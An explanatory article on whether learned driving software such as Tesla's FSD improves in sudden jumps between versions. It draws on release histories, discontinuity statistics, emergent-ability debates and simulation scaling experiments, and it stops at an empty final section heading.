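# Do learned driving and control systems improve in sudden jumps between software versions?

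## What a jump between software versions would be

Developers of self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems send new software to the cars wirelessly, weeks or months apart, and owners expect each version to drive a little better than the last. In recent years, several developers have replaced hand-written rules for when to brake, yield or turn with neural networks that learn from recorded driving. Some report that a single release then made the system many times better. It is unclear whether these gains are real or larger than steady improvement would have produced over the same months.

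Most of the version-by-version evidence concerns one product, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that a human must watch at all times. Tesla began sending version 12 (v12) to customers in January 2024. Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving* (2024) included the release notes, in which Tesla said that a single neural network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code for city driving. Tesla's line count indicates how much the software changed, but not how much the driving changed, if at all. Owners soon praised v12 online, but the reviewer in CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Version 12* (2024) had seen similar excitement about "probably every single version of FSD" and had routinely been disappointed when he tried the software in his own car.

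### How each kind of software decides at a junction

Suppose a car comes up to a four-way stop where a van is already waiting and a cyclist is crossing. Hu (2025), in *Technical Speaking*, describes the conventional design from inside Motional, a developer of driverless cars. Sensor data pass through a chain of modules. Perception detects the sign, the van and the cyclist; tracking follows them from one moment to the next; prediction estimates where each will be in a few seconds; and a hand-written planner uses rules to pick the car's path. The rules might tell the car to stop before the line, let the van go first because it arrived first, and pull out once the cyclist has cleared the lane by a fixed margin. If several paths satisfy the rules, a cost function, also written by programmers, adds up penalties for harsh braking, delay and closeness to others, and the planner takes the path with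 the lowest total. *A Rule-Based Behaviour Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2024) presents a rule engine for urban roads with the rules in explicit layers, which its developers also validated in the real world.

An engineer who dislikes what such a car did can look for the rule responsible. Hu acknowledges this advantage but lists three drawbacks: each module passes on only the information its engineers selected, small perception errors grow before they reach the planner, and rules conflict in unforeseen ways as the system becomes more complex. Motional was promoting a replacement at the time, so the list isn't neutral.

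An end-to-end model goes from sensor input to a driving path or control command with no hand-written decision rules in between. At the four-way stop it consults no rule about who arrived first. It computes a path from the camera images, and training has adjusted it so that its paths resemble what people did in similar scenes. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, showed an early v12 on a livestream in August 2023. According to Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, Musk said that v11 had explicit code for roundabouts and v12 had none, and the car duly waited at a roundabout for two others to pass. At a stop sign it slowed and rolled over the painted line. Ashok Elluswamy, who headed the software team, remarked that only 0.5 percent of human drivers actually stop, and Musk said Tesla had trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted.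 With a hand-written planner, an engineer would have changed a line of code. (Later in the drive the car nearly ran a red light, and Musk took over.)

Human judgement still shapes an end-to-end system because people choose the examples it learns from. According to a biography of Musk quoted in Greenspun (2023), Tesla's project had analysed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars by early 2023. Human labelers graded the clips, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

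Like Tesla, the London start-up Wayve feeds raw sensor data into a neural network. Fortune (2025) reports that Musk was unconvinced when he first heard of the approach. Most real systems, however, mix the two designs. In Motional's learned planner, a network proposes a small set of paths, a conventional optimisation program adds more, and a second learned model ranks them all. Woven by Toyota's *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* describes a single network as the primary source of paths, which leaves room for other sources. Some designs add a thin layer of rules after the network to check each decision for collisions and traffic violations and alter it slightly if needed. FSD was also a mixture for most of 2024, using a network in the city and older code on the highway.

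### The versions of FSD

The dates below involve two car computers. Tesla began installing Hardware 3 (HW3) in new cars in 2019 and the more powerful Hardware 4 (HW4, which it also calls AI4) in January 2023.

| Version | Reached customers | Car computer | What the end-to-end model drove |
|---|---|---|---|
| v10 | In use by May 2022 (v10.12) | HW3 | Nothing; planner mostly hand-written |
| v11 | March 2023 (v11.3.1) | HW3, later also HW4 | Nothing; planner mostly hand-written |
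| v12 | January 2024 (v12.1.2) | HW3 and HW4 | City streets |
| v12.5 | July 2024 | HW4 first, then HW3 | City streets |
| v12.5.5 and v12.5.6 | Late September and October 2024 | HW4 | City and highway |
| v13 | Late November 2024 (v13.2) | HW4 only | City and highway |
| v12.6 | 30 December 2024 | HW3 | City and highway |
| v14 | October 2025 | HW4; a reduced "Lite" version for HW3 from June 2026 | City and highway |
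| v15 | 21 November 2026 | HW4, in the first cars to get it | City and highway |

The v10 entry comes from Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD Beta 10.12 Release Notes and test videos*, which gives a planned release on the weekend of 14–15 May but no year; those dates fell on a weekend in 2022. Sanchez explains in *Tesla rolls out FSD v12 beta* that the versions before v12 already used neural networks in a limited capacity, while programmers had coded many of the car's reactions in advance, so "mostly" is accurate for the planners of v10 and v11.

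Tesla switched to end-to-end learned driving later on highways than on city streets, and the date of the highway switch varied by car. Tesla gave the Model Y with HW4 priority for v12.5 and claimed a learned system only for city streets, according to Tesla North's *2024.20.10 Release Notes* (2024). The notes for v12.5.4.2 on HW3 cars, in Not Tesla App's *Update 2024.33.5 (FSD 12.5.4.2)*, still listed end-to-end highway driving as an upcoming improvement. The Cybertruck got it first, with v12.5.5, which TechRadar's *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving update promises smoother lane changes and more decisive action* covers. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving*, dates the change to the end of September 2024. Other HW4 cars followed with v12.5.6, which John (2024) reported on 8 October in *Tesla releases FSD v12.5.6*. HW3 cars got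 it with v12.6, which Not Tesla App's *Update 2024.45.25.10 (FSD 12.6)* (2024) dates to 30 December. Elluswamy's team had also added a few improvements from v13 by then, according to Tesla North's *2024.45.25.10 Release Notes* (2024), so v12.6 was not purely older software despite its lower number.

A version number is therefore a poor label for an experiment. Highway results labelled "v12.5" can come from either kind of planner, a problem Hetzner raises about volunteers' figures for that version. Comparing v12 on all cars with v13 also means comparing a fleet that includes HW3 cars with one that has none. And the customer release date can come long after the software was ready to drive. techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View* notes that Tesla had been testing v15 in its robotaxis for months. It also reports Musk's statement that the model has roughly ten times as many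 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the one before, a figure Tesla has not documented. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reports that the first builds went to the early-access group, a small set of drivers who receive new versions before the rest of the fleet. Tesla did the same with v12, and Electrek described those testers as the most used to the system and "known to be less critical of Tesla".

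### Years of progress at once

Any useful definition of a jump has to subtract the improvement expected from the usual rate of progress over the time between releases. Otherwise, a developer that improves its software a little every week but ships it once a year would be counted as making a jump with each release, because customers see a year of steady progress on one day.

AI Impacts, a research group, defined such jumps, which it calls discontinuities, while collecting historical cases of abrupt technological progress. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* converts the gain since the last data point into years by dividing it by the earlier rate of progress, then subtracts the years that actually passed. In the group's example, a measure had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600, and five years later it stood at 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years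 of progress at the old rate. Since five years had passed, the discontinuity is 95 years.

Where performance grows by a constant factor each year, the same arithmetic works on logarithms. Let performance double every year, and let a release that comes after six months quadruple it. Quadrupling is two doublings, or two years of progress, and it took half a year:

excess = log₂(4) − 0.5 = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 years.

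The answer depends heavily on the earlier trend. If performance had been doubling every six months, the same release would represent one year of progress in half a year, an excess of only 0.5 years. If there had been no earlier progress, the calculation would require dividing by zero. For this reason, AI Impacts does not score a point with fewer than two earlier ones, and it uses the word "robust" only when a researcher judged that the new point clearly departed from an established trend. When data are sparse or noisy, a point off the trend line is unsurprising.

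AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "substantial" if it equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and "large" if it equals at least a hundred. Those thresholds suit records that run for decades or centuries, but they are far too high for a product whose entries in the table above span four and a half years. If performance doubled every year, a release after six months would have to improve it about 1,450-fold to count as substantial. The 25-fold gain that Tesla claims for v15 would be less than five years of progress at that pace. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) reports no discontinuity of more than ten years from AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, or from any chess program between 1984 and 2018. Driving software can still be measured in years of progress against an earlier trend. A jump, for FSD or any similar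 system, is then a change at one release that is clearly larger than the earlier trend predicts for the time elapsed.

### A step in level and a steeper slope

A new design can raise performance immediately, or it can make later versions improve faster. Suppose a system covers 100 miles between serious errors, and that distance doubles every year. One release might raise the distance to 400 miles at once and leave the yearly doubling unchanged. Another might change nothing at first but make the distance quadruple every year. After one year, the first system would cover 800 miles between serious errors and the second 400, but after two years both would cover 1,600. Comparing only the version before the change with the version two years later would not show which of the two happened.

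Past technologies have shown both sudden steps and changes in slope. When AI Impacts treated land speed records as a single linear trend, it found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, yet around the arrival of jet-propelled cars the pace rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year. In airspeed records, the Fairey Delta 2 flight of 1956 was a step equal to 19 years of progress, and it also marked a rise in annual growth from 16 to 129 miles per hour. A step shows up in the first weeks of a release, if enough people drive enough miles. Detecting a change in slope takes data from several later releases, and AI Impacts starts a new, faster trend only at the third point. When v12 came out, Electrek in effect argued for a change in slope, saying that the software did not have to work right away because more training could improve the network over time.

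### Counting rare events

Nearly all the evidence on driving software is counts of problems over some number of miles. One commonly counted problem is the disengagement, when the human takes over from the system or the system hands back control. The volunteer-run *FSD Community Tracker* classes a disengagement as critical if it involved safety, such as avoiding an accident or running a red light, and as non-critical if the car was only in the wrong lane or discourteous.

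Twenty critical disengagements in 4,000 miles is a rate of 5 per 1,000 miles. Developers and enthusiasts usually quote the inverse, 200 miles per critical disengagement, which is easy to average incorrectly. If one driver has 1 event in 1,000 miles and another has 10 in 1,000, the mean of their two scores is 550 miles per event, but together they drove 2,000 miles with 11 events, which is 182 miles per event.

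Counts also vary by chance. If events occur independently and at a steady rate, their number follows the Poisson distribution, which gives a range of true rates that fit the observed count. For 20 events, the 95 percent interval runs from 12.2 to 30.9. Over 4,000 miles, that is 3.1 to 7.7 events per 1,000 miles, or one event every 130 to 327 miles. Real driving doesn't fit these assumptions as neatly. A driver who passes the same badly marked junction every morning can log the same failure ten times, and the interval should then be wider.

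The rate ratio is the new version's event rate divided by the old version's, so a value below 1 means fewer events per mile. If the old version had those 20 events in 4,000 miles and the new one has 10 in 6,000, the rates are 5 and 1.67 per 1,000 miles, and the ratio is 0.33, a threefold improvement. An approximate 95 percent interval comes from dividing and multiplying the ratio by *e* raised to the power 1.96 × √(1/20 + 1/10), which is 2.14. The interval is 0.16 to 0.71, so the improvement could be anywhere from 1.4-fold to 6.4-fold. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. But if performance had been doubling every year and the new version came out a year after the old, the trend alone would give a twofold improvement. That is well inside the interval, so the data would show that the new version is better but not that there was a jump.

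When a version has had no events, the ratio is zero and this formula for the interval doesn't work. By the rule of three, the true rate after *n* miles without an event is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. This follows from the Poisson probability of seeing no events, *e* to the power of minus the expected number of events, which is about 5 percent when that number is 3. A driver with 3,000 miles without an event can therefore conclude only that the rate is below about 1 per 1,000 miles. Even if a version needed a critical takeover every 1,500 miles on average, about one driver in seven would go 3,000 miles without one.

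## Reasons to expect jumps, and reasons to expect steady gains

Engineers who favour end-to-end driving have offered several reasons to expect a tenfold gain from one release, though some of these reasons could explain only a modest gain.

### What a learned planner could gain at once

Elluswamy gave Tesla's reasons in a post on X, which wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) dates to 25 October 2025. *Introduction*, an essay on a personal blog, quotes his list. In one of his examples, a large puddle covers the car's lane, and the car must enter the oncoming lane to avoid it. Entering that lane is usually dangerous, but here the road is visible far enough ahead to rule out an oncoming car. A programmer could write a rule for the puddle, with a minimum size and a minimum sight distance, but might then need another for a dog at the kerb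 that may or may not be about to cross. Rules conflict more as they multiply, which is the drawback Hu listed, and at some point a new rule breaks about as much as it fixes, so more programming no longer improves the hand-written planner.

With a trained model, the developer can add recordings of people driving round puddles without specifying when they do it. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports Elluswamy's view that the network learns such value judgements from human driving. But a limit on how good the old software could get doesn't guarantee a jump, since v12 could have started at about v11's level and improved faster from there.

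Elluswamy argues for joint training because information gets lost between separate modules. Engineers normally train a perception module to locate objects accurately, and they penalise it equally for misplacing a parked car by 30 centimetres whether that car is beside the lane or across a field. When they train the whole network together, a steering error corrects every parameter back to the camera input, so the network learns to be accurate where accuracy affects the drive. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, tells Sequoia Capital in *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that his company has argued since 2017 for replacing separately engineered components with a single network.

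The share of critical errors caused by information lost between modules limits the possible gain from joint training. If that share is *f*, removing all of those errors multiplies the distance between critical errors by 1/(1 − *f*). The distance would double if the share were half, but a tenfold gain would require a share of 90 percent, and Elluswamy's list gives no figure for it. *Introduction* also points out that a model trained to copy people can learn the wrong cause. For example, it may learn to brake whenever the car ahead shows its brake lights, and then stop hard when that driver has braked by mistake. New errors like this would offset part of the gain.

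A release can also improve a lot because it combines many changes. Tesla's plan for v13, which Teslarati (2024) reproduced, listed full-resolution video at 36 frames a second, networks designed for the HW4 computer, a model three times as large, 4.2 times as much training data and five times as much computing power for training. Suppose that four changes each remove 40 percent of the errors that the others leave. Together they would cut errors by a factor of 1/0.6⁴, or 7.7, although none would bring a twofold gain alone. This estimate is optimistic, because in practice two changes often fix the same errors. Drivers would experience a real jump, but it would be little evidence about the effect of switching from rules to learning, because on HW4 cars v13 replaced one end-to-end model with another.

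Tesla also decided which changes belonged to which version. The notes for v13.2 in Tesla Oracle's *Tesla starts FSD v13 rollout to early access non-employees (Release Notes)* (2024) include the extra data and computing power and a halved delay between camera and control. Nine months later, according to Tessie's *Version 2025.26.7.10* (2025), the notes for v13 in Australia and New Zealand still listed the threefold larger model as an upcoming improvement. Deadlines affected these decisions too. Electrek (2024) reports that v13 missed its October target and that Tesla sent v13.1 to a limited number of cars in the last hours of November, without some of the major improvements it had announced.

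### Why the gains might come steadily anyway

In many machine-learning problems, error falls as a power of the amount of training data *D*:

error rate = *a* × *D*^(−α),

where *a* and α are constants that depend on the task. Researchers have fitted such curves, called scaling laws, to driving models in simulation. Take α = 0.5, for easy arithmetic. The 4.2-fold increase in v13's data would then cut errors roughly in half, and a 25-fold cut would need 625 times as much data. No quantity of data is special on this curve. Doubling it brings the same percentage gain whether the developer starts with a thousand hours of driving or a million. A sudden gain would need a sudden increase in data, or some other change that moves the whole curve.

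Driving systems can fail in many different ways, which is another reason to expect steady gains. A system with 100 kinds of failure, each occurring once every 10,000 miles, would fail about once every 100 miles. If engineers collected examples of one kind, retrained the system and eliminated that failure, the distance between failures would rise to about 101 miles. techAU similarly describes FSD updates as usually improving one behaviour at a time. Real failures differ in frequency, so if a team fixes the most common ones first, each later fix reduces the total by less.

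Rewriting the software can also make some of the driving worse. The old planner's rules may have covered odd junctions that the new model has rarely seen. If the old version had ten problems per 1,000 miles, and the new one fixes eight of them but adds four, it has six, which is a 1.7-fold improvement after what may have been years of work. Tesla told JPMorgan analysts at a briefing before v15 came out that new functions must not cause regressions in existing driving, according to Motori Magazine's *Tesla presenta FSD v15 e aggiorna i piani per Optimus*.

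Learned systems also lose behaviour this way. The reviewer in Teslarati's *Tesla refines Full Self-Driving* (2025) found "serious regressions" in v14.2.1. One driving mode would not go more than 10 mph over the limit on freeways, and the car several times misread a Route 30 sign as a 30 mph limit and began to slow from 55 mph. He found the next build much better. This is one person's account, and because both builds were end to end, it doesn't show what v12 lost when Tesla removed v11's rules.

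A bigger model can also start out worse than a smaller one. In April 2026, Teslarati's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk says next FSD release is the one* reported that Musk attributed the long wait for v15 to the small model in customers' cars, which had improved so quickly that the large one had "not yet caught up". A cautious developer holds back the new model until it is at least as good as the old one. Customers then get only a small gain on release day if the developer ships the new model as soon as it catches up, and a larger one if the developer waits.

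### Shipping a year's work on one day

Gaps between releases are enough to turn steady progress into jumps for customers. If performance doubles every *d* months inside the company and releases are *T* months apart, customers see it improve by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) with each release. Longer gaps produce larger jumps, even if the rate of progress stays the same.

| Months between releases | Step if performance doubles every year | Step if it doubles every six months |
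|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06-fold | 1.12-fold |
| 3 | 1.19-fold | 1.41-fold |
| 6 | 1.41-fold | 2-fold |
| 13 | 2.1-fold | 4.5-fold |

The last row covers the 13 months between the first v14 and v15. Batching alone would produce the 25-fold gain that Tesla claims only if performance had doubled every 2.8 months. That is very fast, so if the 25-fold figure is right, something besides batching probably contributed.

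During the 13-month wait, though, customers received a series of smaller v14 releases, up to v14.3.13. If these improved the driving, the step from the last of them to v15 is smaller than the step from the first. Tesla was developing the large model at the same time. According to Motori Magazine's account of the analysts' briefing, v15 rested on seven core technologies, and Tesla was already trying about 40 percent of them in its Austin robotaxis. Those cars may have had part of the gain months before any customer did. Event rates from a series of internal builds, tested on the same roads, would show whether the large model improved gradually or all at once, which release dates can't show.

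### How the measure bends the curve

Even with perfect data, the choice of metric can make steady progress look sudden or sudden progress look small. A car that averages *m* miles between events has an *e*^(−*L*/*m*) chance of driving *L* miles without one, by the Poisson formula behind the rule of three.

| Average miles per event | 20-mile trips with no event | 500-mile journeys with no event |
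|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82% | 0.7% |
| 200 | 90% | 8% |
| 500 | 96% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 95% |

When a commuter's car goes from 100 miles per event to 1,000, their share of event-free trips rises from 82 to 98 percent, which feels like a modest improvement to an already good system. The same tenfold improvement takes someone on a 500-mile drive from almost never finishing without an event to doing so more than half the time. The improvement would also seem larger to the commuter if they counted the trips with an event, which fell from 18 to 2 percent.

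Judging a system by long journeys can make steady improvement look like a breakthrough. Suppose the average distance between events starts at 100 miles and doubles every year. The share of 500-mile journeys with no events rises from 0.7 percent to 8, 29, 54 and 73 percent over the next four years. An enthusiast who posts only about journeys of that length would report that the system rarely succeeded for the first year or two and then suddenly started working.

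Measuring progress in miles per event can also make steady improvement look like a jump, because miles per event is the reciprocal of the event rate. In the example with 100 kinds of failure, each fix lowers the event rate by the same amount, so a graph of that rate is a straight line. Miles per event, however, rises from 100 to only 200 after the first 50 fixes, then reaches 1,000 after 90 and 10,000 after 99.

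### The dispute over sudden abilities in language models

Researchers who study language models have argued about sudden jumps since 2022, when Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for tasks on which small models perform no better than chance and larger ones suddenly do well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and some coding tasks as examples.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. A test that requires an exact match gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. Suppose a model must get all ten parts of an answer right to pass. If it gets each part right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, it passes 3 percent of the time. At 90 percent per part, it passes 35 percent of the time. When Schaeffer and his co-authors plotted continuous measures, such as the probability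 the model assigned to the correct answer, most of the curves became smooth.

An event-free journey is the same kind of test, in which every mile is a part that has to go right. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) calculates that if errors on each part fall as a power α of scale, a test with *k* parts needs about *k*^(1/α) times the scale of a one-part test to reach the same pass mark. A 500-mile journey is 25 times as long as a 20-mile trip, so with α = 0.5 again, a developer would need about 625 times as much data to make the long journeys as reliable as the short ones. The paper also reports experiments with trained models in which scores jumped on items with several parts and rose gradually on items with one.

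Other researchers found jumps that better scoring didn't remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested models on two multiple-choice exams at intermediate points in training. They measured ordinary accuracy, the probability given to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which sums squared errors in the predicted probabilities. On all three, performance stayed flat until the model's training loss (its average error at predicting text) fell below a threshold, and then improved. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that Du and colleagues then defined an emergent ability by that loss rather than by model size.

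*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises Schaeffer's case more bluntly. It lists modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script among tasks that jump even on continuous measures. It also faults the score that Schaeffer and his co-authors used to search a large set of benchmarks for jumps. Four models of increasing size with results of 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent get a score of 8.5, which is below the threshold Schaeffer's team used, although most people would call the last step a jump.

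Jumps may also come from chance in training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models to add numbers, changing only the random seed, and tested them on longer sums. Even on a continuous measure of error, the results fell into two clusters instead of spreading around an average. If driving behaves like addition in this respect, which nobody has shown, a developer that trains a few large driving models could get a jump with one of them by luck. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found abrupt changes at the same point on several continuous measures, including the range of vocabulary. It adds that Schaeffer and his co-authors accepted that some jumps might be genuine.

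So the dispute is over how many of the jumps still appear with better measurement. For any claimed jump, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests examining the metric first, and also repeating the test on different subsets of the data and looking for a mechanism inside the model.

Much of the metric argument carries over to driving, and it applies to disengagements as well as to the share of clean trips. A disengagement is a pass-or-fail measure, because a driver takes over when the car's behaviour crosses some personal limit. Suppose the safety margin at junctions follows a bell curve, and the driver takes over whenever it falls more than two standard deviations below the old version's average. That happens at 2.3 percent of junctions. A new version that raises the average margin by one standard deviation cuts takeovers to 0.13 percent, a 17-fold reduction. Another improvement of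 the same size would cut them by a further factor of 43. Real margins probably have more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, so both reductions would be smaller, but steady improvement in how a car drives could still produce very large drops in how often people intervene.

Those multiples would still be real improvements, because a driver who takes over one-seventeenth as often is better off whether the software's underlying ability rose suddenly or steadily. In driving, the metric argument is mainly a reason not to infer a breakthrough in the software from a large fall in events.

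The replies to Schaeffer apply less well to FSD. Du and colleagues could compare many stages of training because they had the models and their losses. Outsiders have neither for FSD, so they can't check whether a release improved because its training loss crossed some threshold. Language-model studies also change one thing, such as size, and keep the training method much the same, whereas a new version of FSD often comes with different data, a different model and sometimes a different computer.

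### How often technologies jump

Theory allows for both outcomes, so the history of other technologies is useful evidence. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises AI Impacts' search for jumps in 37 technological trends (38 in her summary). The team found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, by the measure in years described earlier, and five more that brought between ten and a hundred years. About a third of the trends contained at least one of the largest jumps. That share is an upper bound for technology in general, because the team picked many of the trends after someone suggested they contained jumps. On average, the largest jumps accounted for 14 percent of a trend's total progress.

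A threshold can turn steady progress into a jump in the record. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not set a transatlantic record until one could fly roughly 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright Flyer of 1903 could reach about 30 miles per hour, close to the average speed of the record liner in 1909, so with enough range it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Driving software could show a similar jump if a developer counted only complete journeys without a human, because years of improvement would not show in the count until the car could finish one.

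The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier points. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. If ship size was instead growing hyperbolically, as the data for warships suggest, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

Image recognition is closer to driving, but there is just as little data. In 2010 and 2011, every team in the ImageNet contest mislabelled at least a quarter of the images, and in 2012 AlexNet mislabelled 16.4 percent. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* equates this improvement to three years of progress if one graphs the error rate, four if one graphs its logarithm and six if one graphs its inverse. With only two years of earlier results, AI Impacts could not tell which graph was right. Miles per critical disengagement is also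 the inverse of an error rate, and AlexNet's gain looked largest when graphed that way.

Features of products, such as the size of ships, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend, counting small and doubtful ones, against 0.7 for other measures. Measures of overall performance jumped less often than measures of side features. If that holds for cars, sudden new abilities, such as reversing out of a parking space, should be more common than sudden falls in the rate of dangerous errors. Grace also noticed that 15 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, people who see a real jump in driving software should also expect faster progress after it.

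### The forecasters' disagreement

People who forecast AI have drawn opposite lessons from this kind of history. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, holds that when many people are working towards something valuable, most progress is gradual by most measures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects more abrupt change. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his objection with a hypothetical system whose ability rises from 66 to 200 in a year and transforms society. Someone later shows that, by the right metric, the pace never changed. Yudkowsky is less impressed than Christiano by the record of past technologies because a smooth curve found afterwards would have been little help to people at the time.

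*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes another argument for a jump, from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share 95 percent of their DNA yet differ enormously in what they can do, which "lightly suggests a critical threshold" for general intelligence. This comparison provides little evidence about whether driving has a similar threshold.

Games are a closer comparison. In a discussion among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano asked whether neural networks that evaluate positions had caused a noticeable jump in the strength of chess programs. He attributed the fast progress in go to how little anyone had invested in it before. Grace describes AI Impacts' chess record as so smooth that a point four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. But the record ends in 2018, which is too early to answer Christiano's question with much confidence.

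Christiano includes self-driving cars among the technologies that fit his view. He argues that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and that in an important field people notice it and invest in it well before it takes the lead. Observers can then see it gradually catch up. He makes an exception for large private projects that don't disclose their progress, where insiders have the data and outsiders see only a sudden jump. FSD is somewhere in between. Musk livestreamed a drive with v12 five months before customers got it, but a single drive doesn't provide an event rate to plot.

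One critic replied that Christiano's prediction depends on how broadly he defines a field. Self-driving as a whole has attracted billions of dollars and thousands of engineers, so Christiano's view implies smooth progress. End-to-end driving was a much smaller field when Wayve started in 2017, and progress in small fields can jump. The critic thought a new idea would more often change the rate of improvement than cause an immediate jump in performance, because the first working version is usually only slightly better than what it replaces.

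According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky has said seriously that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car, because governments have to approve the cars and can take their time. Approval also causes jumps in what owners can use. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports that a growing number of European countries have accepted the approval that the Netherlands gave FSD in April 2026. Owners in those countries got several years of improvements at once when they could first switch it on.

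## Experiments on driving models in simulation

In a simulator, researchers can send two models through the same junctions, past the same cyclists and parked vans. No driver chooses the route or decides when to take over, so any difference in results comes from the models or from chance. Researchers can also change just the amount of training data or just the planner, which Tesla's customers can't do. However, none of the models in the experiments below is a released product.

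### Predicting a path and driving it

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compares the two main ways of testing a planner. Both tests use nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. In the open-loop test, the car follows the human driver's recorded path whatever the planner predicts, and the score depends on how close the predictions come to that path over the next eight seconds. In the closed-loop test, the planner drives the car for 15 seconds, and the score depends on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. Other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements (the non-reactive version) or follow a simple rule for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead (the reactive version).

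A planner can do well on an open-loop test and badly on a closed-loop one, or the reverse. In one scene, a hand-written planner chose a different lane from the human driver, which gave it a low open-loop score, but it stayed on the road. A small learned model predicted the human's lane correctly. When it drove the car, small errors moved the car off that path, the next predictions extended those errors, and the car eventually left the road.

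Engineers call this problem covariate shift. The model learned from recordings of people driving well, which contain few views from a car drifting out of its lane. Suppose a model makes ten decisions a second for 30 seconds, and each decision has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being bad in familiar situations. In an open-loop test, the recording keeps the car on the human's path, so the model makes an average of 0.3 bad decisions out of 300. If the model drives instead, and one bad decision puts the car in such an unfamiliar position that every later decision is bad too, the average rises to 41. This is a worst case, because real models often recover.

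### From 16 hours of driving to 8,192

*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an end-to-end model gains from more data. The model, developed at the chipmaker NVIDIA, takes a front-camera image, the car's current motion and an instruction such as an upcoming turn, and computes the car's path for the next three seconds. The team trained it on ten datasets, from 16 to 8,192 hours of driving, each containing the previous one and twice as large. The test drives came from areas absent from the training data.

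The main open-loop measure was the distance between the predicted and actual positions after three seconds. It followed the curve

*y* = *e* + *b* × *x*^*c*,

where *y* is the error and *x* is the number of hours. The constant *e* is a floor that no amount of data removes, which the simpler scaling law described earlier leaves out. On a scale where the error with 16 hours of data is 1, the fitted values were *e* = 0.543, *b* = 1.358 and *c* = −0.396. By this curve, 512 times as much data cut the error by 42 percent, and unlimited data would cut what remained by less than 7 percent. Naumann's team estimated that a further 1 percent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, 3 percent about 29,000 and 5 percent about 273,000.

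In something close to a test for a jump, the team also fitted a curve to the results up to 2,048 hours and used it to predict how much data the model would need to reach the error measured at 8,192 hours. The prediction was 4,793 hours, but the model needed 1.7 times as much. The last doublings therefore brought less improvement than the earlier trend predicted, whereas a jump would have brought more.

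A larger network made better use of the data. The team replaced the 11.2-million-parameter image processor with one that had 24.3 million parameters. The new network matched the old one's best result with about 3,000 hours of driving instead of 8,192, or 63 percent less data, but the gain in accuracy was small. On the fitted curve, the old network's error was only about 3 percent higher at 3,000 hours than at 8,192, so with the same 3,000 hours the new network's error was about 3 percent lower. Adding two side cameras made no difference overall, though it improved lane changes and turns by 4 to 5 percent.

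The size of the improvement also depended on the measure. Over the same range of data, the share of predictions that ended more than two metres from the human's position fell by about 59 percent, while the average distance fell by 42 percent. Naumann's team expected a pass-or-fail measure to fall more steeply.

The team ran the models in closed loop in NVIDIA's simulator and measured how far they drove, on average, before leaving the road. This distance grew until the training data reached 256 hours and then stayed at about 1 km, although the open-loop error kept falling through five more doublings of the data. Making the training images look more like the simulator's didn't help, nor did enlarging the planning part of the network. But the team used only two highway scenarios with little traffic, where the model mainly had to stay in its lane, so the plateau might not appear on other roads.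 The models also drove too poorly to represent systems that people can buy, since they left an easy highway about once per kilometre.

The model probably plateaued because extra recordings of ordinary driving did little to teach it how to steer back once it had drifted. Compounding errors alone don't explain the plateau, because in the earlier example, halving the chance of a first bad decision also roughly halves the bad decisions in closed loop, from 41 to 21. Naumann's team suggest adding examples of recovery from near-failures, or training the model while it drives, but they did not test either idea. If one worked, a single release with a new training method could improve the driving more than years of collecting ordinary data.

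### Why other studies found different results in closed loop

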